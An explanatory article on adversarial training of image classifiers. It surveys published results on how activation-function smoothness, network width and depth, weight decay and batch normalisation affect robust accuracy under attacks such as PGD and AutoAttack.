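# How activation functions, width and depth affect adversarially trained networks

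## What is adversarial training, and which parts of the network are in question?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. An attacker can nearly always make an ordinarily trained network give a wrong answer, even if it classifies photographs well, by shifting each colour value in an image by a few steps on the usual 256-step scale, too little for a person to notice. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists, for reference, one ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of a standard set of test images correctly, but none of them under attack. In adversarial training, the training program alters the images before each update to fool the current network, which then learns from the altered images with their correct labels.

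Adversarial training is applied to a network whose design has already been chosen, and that design may also affect robustness. The design choices considered here are the activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input), the width of the layers, and the depth, or number of layers. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) described a common belief that architecture, apart from size, matters little for robustness, and argued against it.

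### The training objective and one step of the attack

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It nests one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and E the average over the data. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The perturbation δ is the attacker's change to the image, which can move each pixel value by at most the perturbation budget ε. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the permitted change that increases the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer problem by finding parameters that keep the average loss low even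 under that change.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training programs approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε )

The gradient ∇L shows whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, moves every value by the same amount α in that direction, and then clips any value that has left the budget back to its limit. PGD-K repeats this K times. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, starting from a random δ inside the budget. Ten such steps can move a pixel value by up to 20/255, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 16/255. After the last step, the program holds δ fixed and updates θ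 on the altered image as in ordinary training. Ten steps add ten gradient computations to every update, so some experiments on large datasets use PGD-1 instead.

Training with cross-entropy on these altered images is PGD adversarial training. Its main rival is TRADES, a loss from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors a network makes under attack into two kinds: images it gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. TRADES has one term for each:

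CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )

CE is cross-entropy on the clean image, f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term does not use the label and penalises any change in prediction under attack. A larger β makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images.

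### Measuring robustness

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger images and a thousand classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a given size.

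The words "under a stated attack" are needed because accuracy against every permitted perturbation is impractical to compute. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that computing it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack gives only an upper bound on this accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where it failed. A weak attack therefore makes the network look more robust than it is.

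Plain PGD proved weak in ways that varied between networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes this to the fixed step size α, whose best value differs between networks, and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions.

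Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm on a different loss, which divides the margin between classes by another difference of scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
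- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, while Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

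Even among sound models, the choice of attack can change a comparison. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested a variant that stops the training attack early. With one schedule, this lowered a small network's accuracy by only 0.4 points under PGD-10 but by 2.5 points under AutoAttack. Results from the two attacks therefore do not belong in the same ranking, and small gains deserve some suspicion when an experiment on architecture reports only PGD accuracy.

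### Activation functions

Each unit of a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear activation function. Without this function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Xie and colleagues call an activation function smooth if its first derivative is continuous everywhere. By this definition, every function in the table except ReLU is smooth.

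| Function | Formula | Slope at zero | Second derivative at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | jumps from 0 to 1 | undefined |
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| SiLU (Swish) | x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | 1/2 | about 0.80 |
| ELU | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise eˣ − 1 | 1 | jumps from 1 to 0 |

*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines Φ(x) as the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The GELU entry in the last column follows from the second derivative, φ(x)(2 − x²), where φ is the normal density and φ(0) is about 0.40. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives this formula. ELU also has a general form that multiplies the negative branch by a constant, which is smooth only when the constant is 1.

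For Softplus, SiLU and GELU, the second derivative is largest at zero, so the last column also gives their activation curvature, max|σ''|, which is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. Curvature varies a good deal among smooth functions. Xie and colleagues also used a parametric Softplus, (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αx)), where α controls the shape of the curve and is unrelated to the PGD step size. Its second derivative at zero is α/4, or 2.5 at their setting of α = 10. As α grows, the function approaches ReLU and its curvature increases without limit, though it remains smooth.

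The functions also differ away from zero. SiLU and GELU dip slightly below zero for negative inputs before flattening out, while Softplus is positive everywhere. Swapping ReLU for SiLU therefore changes several things at once.

### Width, depth and the name WRN-d-k

Experiments on CIFAR-10 mostly use the wide residual networks of Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*. The building unit is the residual block, which adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

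output = x + F(x)

In these networks, F has two convolutional layers. Each slides 3 × 3 pixel filters over the image and produces a set of filtered maps, or channels. Batch normalisation and an activation function come before each convolution. Because x passes through unchanged, gradients can travel back through many blocks without fading.

The blocks are grouped into three stages. The first works at an image resolution of 32 × 32 and has 16k channels, the second at 16 × 16 with 32k channels, and the third at 8 × 8 with 64k channels. The factor k is the width. In the name WRN-d-k, d is the depth in layers, and *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (2019) gives d = 6N + 4 for a network with N blocks in each stage. WRN-28-10 therefore has four blocks per stage and ten times the original number of channels, and WRN-70-16 has eleven blocks per stage and sixteen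 times the original number.

The parameter count follows almost directly. A 3 × 3 convolution from c channels to c channels has 9c² weights, so doubling the width quadruples the weights, while an extra block only adds its own. Summing over the three stages gives roughly

parameters ≈ 96,768 · N · k²

or 38.7 million for WRN-28-10 and 272 million for WRN-70-16. The true figures are about 36 million and 267 million. The estimate runs slightly high because the first block of each stage receives fewer channels than it puts out. Counts from Zagoruyko and Komodakis show both patterns:

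| Change | Networks | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, with k = 10 | WRN-16-10, WRN-22-10, WRN-28-10 | 17.1, 26.8, 36.5 |
| Width, with d = 40 | WRN-40-1, WRN-40-2, WRN-40-4, WRN-40-8 | 0.6, 2.2, 8.9, 35.7 |

Six more layers add 9.7 million parameters each time, and each doubling of the width multiplies the total by about four.

When N is equal in all stages, the last stage holds about three quarters of these parameters because its layers are the widest. But a block takes about the same number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in every stage, because the last stage applies its many weights at far fewer positions. So once a designer moves blocks or channels between stages, "the same size" can mean either the same number of parameters or the same number of FLOPs.

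### The rest of the training recipe

Several things besides the loss and the architecture affect the result. Batch normalisation standardises a layer's values, using the mean and variance of the current batch of images during training, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. Weight averaging means keeping a running average of the parameters during training and evaluating the network with that average instead of the final values.

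Robust accuracy is surprisingly sensitive to weight decay. Pang and colleagues found that published methods used values between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, apparently without much thought, and that a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, which is more than many proposed improvements add.

Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it runs too long, whereas longer ordinary training generally helps or at least does no harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 56.8% accuracy under PGD-10 shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though its loss on the training images under attack kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. The simple remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the parameters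 from the point when accuracy under attack was highest, preferably measured on a separate validation set.

Rice and colleagues argued that early stopping alone lets PGD adversarial training match TRADES. Gowal and colleagues disagreed. When they applied early stopping to both methods, TRADES had higher robust accuracy (51.91% versus 50.80%) but lower clean accuracy (82.74% versus 84.85%).

### The leaderboard, and how much noise to expect

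RobustBench collects published models and runs AutoAttack on all of them with the same budgets. It excludes networks whose gradients vanish by construction, networks with random outputs, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because these tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust. If someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy. One entry had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but lost first place when a stronger attack reduced it to 73.10%.

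The main CIFAR-10 list in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) contains 98 models published between 2018 and 2024. Their clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower than that of the same or a similar architecture trained ordinarily, though more than half of these comparisons used a related network because no figure existed for the exact one. Robust accuracy on the list ranges from zero to 73.71%. The top entry is a WRN-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images, while the WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04%. These two models differ in size, data and training recipe, so the gap between their scores does not show how much each factor contributed.

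Small differences in accuracy can also be due to chance, because results vary between runs of the same recipe. Gowal and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 ten times with identical settings and obtained a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23%. If the ± is a standard deviation, two single runs would typically differ by around a third of a point, and rarely by a full point. The advantage of TRADES exceeds this variation, though not by a wide margin. Clean accuracy varied much more, at 84.85 ± 1.20%, so a one-point difference in it may be due to chance. With 500,000 additional training images, clean accuracy rose to 90.93 ± 0.25%, a much smaller spread, while the spread in robust accuracy hardly changed.

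## Why would a smooth activation function help adversarial training?

In each update of adversarial training, the attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the optimiser then uses the gradient with respect to the weights. Ordinary training needs only the second. Xie and colleagues argued that ReLU degrades both gradients, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and that this considerably weakens adversarial training. They replaced ReLU with a smooth function and left the rest of the network unchanged.

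The slope matters because backpropagation uses it to compute gradients. To find how the loss responds to a pixel, backpropagation multiplies the weights and activation function slopes along each path from the loss back to the pixel, then adds up the products. A ReLU with a negative input has a slope of zero, so every path through that unit contributes nothing to the sum. As soon as the input turns positive, the slope jumps to one and the same paths count in full.

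ReLU's kink at zero can do harm even though ReLU has a derivative everywhere else and a unit's input is almost never exactly zero. The gradient describes the loss only very close to the current image, but the attack moves the image a finite distance, and some units' inputs cross zero on the way. For those units, the slope at the start of the step is a poor guide to the slope over the rest of it.

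### A one-unit example

Take one unit whose input z rises and falls one for one with a single pixel value, and suppose that the loss rises one for one with the unit's output. The gradient that reaches the pixel through this unit is then just the slope of the activation function at z. For the parametric Softplus with α = 10, that slope is 1 / (1 + e^(−10z)). Moving z from −0.01 to 0.01 has the following effect:

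| | z = −0.01 | z = 0.01 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, output | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| ReLU, slope | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus (α = 10), output | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.010 |
| Softplus (α = 10), slope | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.05 |

When an input moves from just below zero to the same distance above it, the outputs of ReLU and Softplus change by the same small amount. ReLU's gradient jumps from 0 to 1, while Softplus's gradient barely changes.

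PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a jump of this size can make the attacker change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose the rest of the network contributes −0.3 to the pixel's gradient and z starts at −0.01. ReLU adds nothing at this z, so the total is −0.3 and the attacker lowers the pixel. If the step is 0.1, the unit stays off and the loss rises by 0.03. Raising the pixel by 0.1 would have switched the unit on and increased the loss by 0.06. If the attacker had used the Softplus slope to compute the gradient, but left the ReLU in the network, the total would have been 0.475 − 0.3 = 0.175 and the attacker would have raised the pixel.

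The advantage depends on the step size. With a step of 0.005, the unit could not reach zero, so the ReLU gradient would be exactly right and the Softplus slope would be wrong. A smoother slope is therefore useful when steps are long compared with the distance to the kink, because it acts as a kind of average of the slopes along the step. Softplus with α = 10 averages over a fairly narrow range, with its slope rising from 0.05 to 0.95 as z goes from about −0.29 to 0.29.

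A similar problem arises when the optimiser updates the weights. A ReLU unit's incoming weights get no update from an image when z = −0.01 but a full update when z = 0.01. Two altered images that look identical may therefore push the weights in quite different directions.

### Changing only the backward pass

Xie and colleagues tested this explanation on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a residual network with about 26 million parameters. They trained it with PGD-1 and a budget of 4/255, and measured robust accuracy with PGD-200 at the same budget. Gradient quality is unusually important in PGD-1 training because the whole perturbation depends on a single gradient, and no later step can correct it. With ReLU, the network's robust accuracy was 33.0%.

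One of their experiments improves the gradients without changing the kind of function the network computes. Training computes the network's output in a forward pass and the gradients in a backward pass, and the two passes can use different activation functions. Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the slope of Softplus with α = 10 in the backward pass. They did this for the attack alone, for the weight updates alone, and for both.

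| Where the backward pass used the Softplus slope | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (ordinary ReLU) | 33.0% | |
| Attack only | 34.5% | 1.5 |
| Weight updates only | 35.8% | 2.8 |
| Both | 36.9% | 3.9 |

Better gradients helped in both places, and using them in both gave nearly the sum of the separate gains. All four networks are ordinary ReLU networks once training ends, so their differences must come from what they learned. This is good evidence that the quality of gradients during training matters in its own right.

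The weight updates contributed nearly twice as much as the attack. Xie and colleagues argued that ReLU harms adversarial training in particular because the attack needs an extra gradient. The result fits that argument a little awkwardly, since ordinary training also updates its weights. Perhaps the weight gradients are less reliable in adversarial training, where the attack keeps moving images across the points at which units switch on and off, but the ablation does not test this.

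### Replacing ReLU in both passes

The gains grew when Xie and colleagues used smooth functions in the forward pass as well:

| Activation function | Robust accuracy | Gain over ReLU in points |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 33.0% | |
| Softplus (α = 10) | 38.7% | 5.7 |
| SmoothReLU | 40.3% | 7.3 |
| SiLU | 42.3% | 9.3 |

SiLU also raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points, so the improvement under attack did not come at the expense of unaltered images.

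Together, the two tables give a rough idea of how much of the improvement comes from better gradients. Changing only the backward pass produced 3.9 of Softplus's 5.7-point gain, or about two thirds. The remaining 1.8 points came from also using Softplus in the forward pass, which changes the function the network computes and makes the two passes consistent. SiLU beat Softplus by a further 3.6 points, almost as much as the whole gain from better gradients. Both functions are smooth by Xie and colleagues' definition, so smoothness in that sense cannot account for the difference.

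SiLU differs from ReLU in other ways, and one of them offered an obvious alternative explanation. ReLU discards all negative inputs, while SiLU, GELU, ELU and Softplus all let some information through from below zero. Perhaps that was what helped. SmoothReLU, which Xie and colleagues designed to check this, is exactly zero for negative inputs and bends gently upwards from there:

SmoothReLU(x) = x − (1/α) · log(αx + 1) for x ≥ 0, and 0 for x < 0

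For positive inputs, SmoothReLU's slope is αx / (1 + αx), which rises from zero towards 1 without a jump. With α = 10, the slope is 0.5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.91 at x = 1. SmoothReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, as ReLU does, and still gained 7.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore does not require a response to negative inputs, though such a response might help explain the two-point gap between SmoothReLU and SiLU.

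*Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), from a different group, reports the opposite experiment. It tested several activation functions in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, including PReLU, which gives negative inputs a learned slope but generally keeps a kink at zero. PReLU reached 30.38% accuracy under PGD-10, against 30.59% for ReLU, so responding to negative inputs without removing the kink did not help. The two groups used different training recipes, but their results are consistent.

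Xie and colleagues also compared two functions that are almost the same apart from the kink. For negative inputs, ELU in its general form and its variant CELU are

ELU: α(eˣ − 1)  CELU: α(e^(x/α) − 1)

and both leave positive inputs unchanged. At α = 1 they are identical. Both level off at −α for very negative inputs, but they behave differently near zero. ELU's slope just below zero is α, so at α = 2 it drops abruptly from 2 to 1 as the input turns positive. CELU's slope reaches 1 from below whatever the value of α, and the join is always smooth. As Xie and colleagues raised α from 1 to 2, the robust accuracy of the ELU network fell steadily, while CELU held up much better.

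This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the kink, but at α = 2 ELU is also steeper than CELU over a range of negative inputs. At x = −0.5, for example, ELU's slope is about 1.21 and CELU's is 0.78. Steeper slopes can amplify a perturbation as it passes through the network, which might reduce robustness somewhat even without a jump in slope. Still, two controls built in quite different ways both suggest that smoothness helps, and neither depends on SiLU's particular shape.

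They do not establish how gradual the change of slope should be. SmoothReLU and Softplus both approach ReLU as α grows, so a smooth function can behave almost exactly like ReLU. The slope of SiLU rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from about −1.28 to 1.28, a much wider range than for Softplus with α = 10. Activation curvature measures this difference. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) both treat curvature as the property that matters, but they recommend different amounts.

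### More computation did not repair ReLU

Xie and colleagues tried two ways of using more computation to compensate for ReLU's poor gradients. Giving the training attack a second step, so that it could correct mistakes made in the first, raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Doubling the length of training raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

Adding a second attack step raised robust accuracy by less than half of the 1.5 points gained from using the Softplus slope in the attack's single step. It also increased training computation by about half, from two gradients per update to three. This is what one would expect if the direction of the step mattered more than the number of steps. The result does not show what would happen with ten steps, the usual number on CIFAR-10. Each step is then short compared with the perturbation budget and the attack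 can change direction several times, so by the reasoning in the one-unit example, a smooth slope should help less.

Doubling the training time raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. This is weaker evidence about gradients, because it looks much like robust overfitting, which might also have happened with a smooth activation function. The experiment does show that the ReLU network was not simply undertrained.

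### Were the gains real or an effect of the attack?

All of Xie and colleagues' figures depend on PGD. Changing the activation function changes the gradients that this attack uses in testing, as well as those used in training. If a new function made these gradients uninformative, PGD would fail more often and the network would look more robust than it was. Researchers call this gradient masking. Croce and colleagues say that overestimates of robustness are one reason it is hard to identify the most promising ideas in the field.

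Xie and colleagues checked their SiLU network for signs of gradient masking. They increased the number of attack steps until robust accuracy levelled off, which suggests that the attack had not stopped too early. When they enlarged the perturbation budget, accuracy kept falling, as expected when an attack works. They plotted the loss around an image and saw a smoother surface than for the ReLU network, without the jagged or flat regions that typically trap a gradient attack.

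These checks make gross masking unlikely. The ablation is also evidence against it, since masking by a smooth activation function cannot explain a gain of 3.9 points between networks that all use ReLU. But each check still follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. When robust accuracy levels off at 200 steps, running PGD for longer won't find better perturbations, but an attack that uses a different loss or no gradients might, and AutoAttack includes both kinds.

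A later version of the paper, *Revisiting Activation Function Design for Improving Adversarial Robustness at Scale* (2023), repeats the main result of 33.0% for ReLU and 42.3% for SiLU. Its abstract still explains the improvement by harder training examples and better weight updates, and says the benefit extends to larger networks, but it gives no AutoAttack score. There seems to be no published AutoAttack result for the original ResNet-50 models.

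The nearest substitute is *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), which Xie co-wrote. It mainly studied the transformer, a type of network that compares patches of an image with one another instead of sliding filters over it. Earlier work had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and Bai and colleagues suspected that differences in training explained this. Their recipe for ResNet-50 was very close to the one above: PGD-1 with a budget of 4/255, 100 passes through the ImageNet training set, and no regularisation apart from weight decay. They trained the network once with ReLU and once with GELU, the usual activation function in transformers, and tested both versions with attacks of increasing strength.

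| Test attack | ReLU | GELU | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 38.70% | 44.01% | 5.31 |
| PGD-10 | 34.19% | 40.98% | 6.79 |
| PGD-50 | 32.47% | 40.28% | 7.81 |
| PGD-100 | 32.26% | 40.27% | 8.01 |
| AutoAttack | 26.41% | 35.51% | 9.10 |

AutoAttack lowered both scores by about five points, so PGD had overestimated the robustness of both networks, but not the benefit of GELU. The gap between the networks grows with each stronger attack in the table and is largest under AutoAttack. If gradient masking had inflated the GELU network's score, the gap should have shrunk.

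This pattern also agrees with the original argument. If ReLU's gradients are poor for finding adversarial examples, they should weaken the test attack as well as the training attack, and PGD should need more steps to reach full strength. Increasing PGD from 10 steps to 100 lowered the ReLU network's accuracy by a further 1.93 points, but the GELU network's by only 0.71. PGD comparisons on ImageNet may therefore have slightly understated the advantage of smooth functions, although a single pair of networks is weak evidence for that.

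If AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' networks by about as much as it did for these two networks, relative to PGD-100, their 33.0% and 42.3% would fall to roughly 27% and 37.5%. This is only an estimate, since SiLU may behave differently from GELU, but a gain of several points would very probably remain.

With GELU, the ResNet-50 also caught up with the transformer, a network of similar size that had 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues had also tried the transformer's optimiser and strong data augmentation on the ResNet-50. The optimiser made adversarial training collapse, and the augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images, made training unstable. Of the components they borrowed from the transformer, only the activation function helped. However, a smooth function is not a defence by itself. The same transformer uses GELU throughout but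 had 0% robust accuracy at this budget after ordinary training.

### A smaller gain with a faster recipe

Another group, Peng and colleagues, tested the same replacement. They also used a ResNet-50, ImageNet and a budget of 4/255, but they trained with a fast adversarial recipe to save time and evaluated each activation function with PGD-10.

| Activation function | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
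|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| GELU | 57.48% | 33.12% |
| SiLU | 58.19% | 34.07% |

The order was the same, and clean accuracy again rose slightly. But SiLU gained 3.48 points, little more than a third of the 9.3 points that Xie and colleagues reported.

Chance is unlikely to explain the result. Peng and colleagues trained their ReLU baseline three times and evaluated each network three times, and the standard deviation of its robust accuracy was 0.15 points. They also added SiLU to a ResNet-50 that they had already improved by redistributing its depth and width, changing its first layers and inserting blocks that reweight the channels. SiLU raised that network's robust accuracy by 3.22 points, from 36.43% to 39.65%, so its benefit hardly overlapped with that of the other changes. Peng and colleagues also tested their finished designs with AutoAttack, but those scores reflect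 all the changes together, not the effect of the activation function alone.

The weaker test attack explains only a small part of the gap. In the networks of Bai and colleagues, GELU's advantage was 1.2 points smaller under PGD-10 than under PGD-100. Adding a similar amount to Peng and colleagues' gain for SiLU would still leave it below five points. The training recipe probably explains most of the rest. The ReLU network of Peng and colleagues had a clean accuracy more than ten points below that of Bai and colleagues, which suggests that the fast recipe left the ResNet-50 well short of what it can learn. A smooth activation function may need longer training to show its full effect.

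Two groups have found that smooth functions outperform ReLU on ImageNet, by roughly three to nine points depending on the function, the training recipe and the attack. The evidence on CIFAR-10 is less consistent, and Xie and colleagues themselves reported exceptions there.

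## Do smooth activations beat ReLU in other experiments?

On CIFAR-10, the same smooth activation function can beat ReLU in one experiment and lose to it in another. SiLU added 9.3 points on ImageNet but made a network clearly worse in Xie and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 test. Gowal and colleagues found SiLU the best of six functions, though by only about half a point to one point. Pang and colleagues found that Softplus helped a small network but made little difference to large ones. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used two training recipes. ReLU usually won under one, and SiLU won under the other.

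Two smaller tests are more recent. *GmNet* (2025) includes one comparison of GELU with ReLU. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven functions.

| Source | Dataset | Network | Training attack | Weight decay | Extra data | Test attack | Difference from ReLU in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
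| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | PGD-1 | not stated | none | AutoAttack | Softplus +2.3, GELU +0.7; SiLU and ELU clearly worse |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | PGD-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | none | AutoPGD and MultiTargeted | SiLU +0.60, GELU −0.14, Softplus −0.19, ELU −1.60 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | PGD-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 500,000 images | AutoPGD and MultiTargeted | SiLU +1.13, GELU +0.96, Softplus −0.58, ELU −1.93 |
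| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ (ELU: 5 × 10⁻⁵) | none | PGD-10 | Softplus +0.72, GELU −1.37, ELU −1.50 |
| Pang and colleagues, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | none | AutoAttack | Softplus +1.45 |
| Pang and colleagues, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | PGD-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | none | AutoAttack | Softplus +0.08 |
| Pang and colleagues, TRADES | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-20 | PGD-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | none | AutoAttack | Softplus −0.18 |
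| Huang and colleagues, basic recipe | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | several sizes | PGD-10 (PGD-7 on Tiny-ImageNet) | tuned for each function | none | several | ReLU ahead in most cases |
| Huang and colleagues, longer recipe | CIFAR-10 | several sizes | PGD-10 | not stated | none | several | SiLU ahead |
| *GmNet* | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 with gates | not stated | not stated | none | PGD | GELU +1.0 |
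| Dang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | PGD | not stated | none | one gradient step | ReLU best overall |

### The comparisons from 2020

Xie and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18, a residual network with about 11 million parameters, using a single-step attack with a step size equal to the full perturbation budget. Softplus improved robustness over ReLU the most, GELU the least, and SmoothReLU by an amount in between, all with about the same clean accuracy as ReLU. SiLU and ELU did much worse than ReLU, and their training errors were 4.1 and 10.6 points higher, respectively.

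The SiLU and ELU networks failed to learn even their training images, so overfitting was not the problem. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to the training settings. Xie and colleagues suspected that these settings were the cause and left the search for better ones to future work.

Gowal and colleagues used a larger network and ten attack steps, with the same weight decay for every activation function. They tested with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. On two published networks, these three attacks together came within 0.1 points of the full AutoAttack's result.

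Gowal and colleagues found that SiLU came first both with and without extra data. Without extra data, their table lists 51.40% accuracy for SiLU and 50.80% for ReLU, a difference of 0.60 points. Their text gives the difference as 0.8 points, but the table is the better guide because it has the measured accuracies. With 500,000 extra images, SiLU reached 59.54% and ReLU 58.41%. GELU was level with ReLU without the extra images and almost a point ahead with them. Softplus and ELU trailed in both settings, and Gowal and colleagues concluded that "ReLU remains a good choice".

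Pang and colleagues found that Softplus beat ReLU in a ResNet-18, but GELU did worse than ReLU. They did not test SiLU. They had to cut the weight decay to a tenth of its usual value for ELU, CELU, tanh and SELU (a scaled version of ELU), because these functions did much worse at the usual value. Even then, all four trailed ReLU by 1.5 to 4.5 points.

Pang and colleagues noticed that functions with negative outputs tended to do badly, and suggested that networks on CIFAR-10 do better with functions that never go below zero. Gowal and colleagues' results do not fit this. SiLU and Leaky ReLU both have negative outputs, but SiLU came first, and Leaky ReLU was slightly ahead of ReLU in both data settings.

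The results for Softplus may disagree partly because the papers used that name for different functions. Pang and colleagues took their settings from Xie and colleagues, who used the parametric Softplus with α = 10. Gowal and colleagues give no value of α. If they used the plain function, its curvature was 0.25 instead of 2.5.

The choice of test attack matters here too. Pang and colleagues used only PGD-10 for their main comparison of activation functions, but they also tested eight pairs of ReLU and Softplus networks with both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. In six pairs, Softplus did better relative to ReLU under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. The shift was about half a point for ResNet-18. GELU's 1.37-point deficit might therefore shrink under AutoAttack, but a half-point shift would not eliminate it.

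### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Huang and colleagues pointed out that earlier comparisons had mostly used the same training settings for every activation function. Settings that suit ReLU may not suit SiLU, so the results could partly reflect how well the settings fit each function. The researchers therefore tried weight decays of 1, 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁴ with each of four functions (ReLU, SiLU, Softplus and GELU) and compared each function at its best weight decay.

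The best value differed between functions and was generally towards the higher end. But the smooth functions worked well only when weight decay was not applied to the batch normalisation scale and shift. Many training programs apply weight decay to every parameter by default, so a researcher who only swaps ReLU for SiLU can easily miss this.

Huang and colleagues measured this effect without explaining it, but the formulas suggest a reason. Suppose that batch normalisation turns a standardised value z into γz, where γ is the learned scale, and leave the shift at zero for simplicity. For any positive γ,

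ReLU(γz) / γ = ReLU(z)

SiLU(γz) / γ = z / (1 + e^(−γz))

Shrinking γ makes ReLU's output smaller but does not change the function's shape. Later weights can make up for the lost size, and if another batch normalisation follows, it restores the size automatically. With SiLU, a smaller γ also changes the shape. As γ approaches zero, the second expression approaches z/2, which is a straight line, and a network with only linear activations can learn very little.

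The next table shows the outputs for z = −2 and z = 2, divided by γ so that only the change of shape remains. The values of γ are illustrative.

| Scale γ | ReLU | Softplus (α = 10) | SiLU | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 0.00 and 2.00 | −0.24 and 1.76 | −0.86 and 2 |
| 0.25 | 0 and 2 | 0.00 and 2.00 | −0.76 and 1.24 | −1.57 and 2 |
| 0.1 | 0 and 2 | 0.13 and 2.13 | −0.90 and 1.10 | −1.81 and 2 |

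At γ = 0.1, SiLU is close to a line through −1 and 1, and ELU is close to a line through −2 and 2. Softplus with α = 10 still looks much like ReLU because it bends so sharply at zero that even small inputs reach its flat and steep parts.

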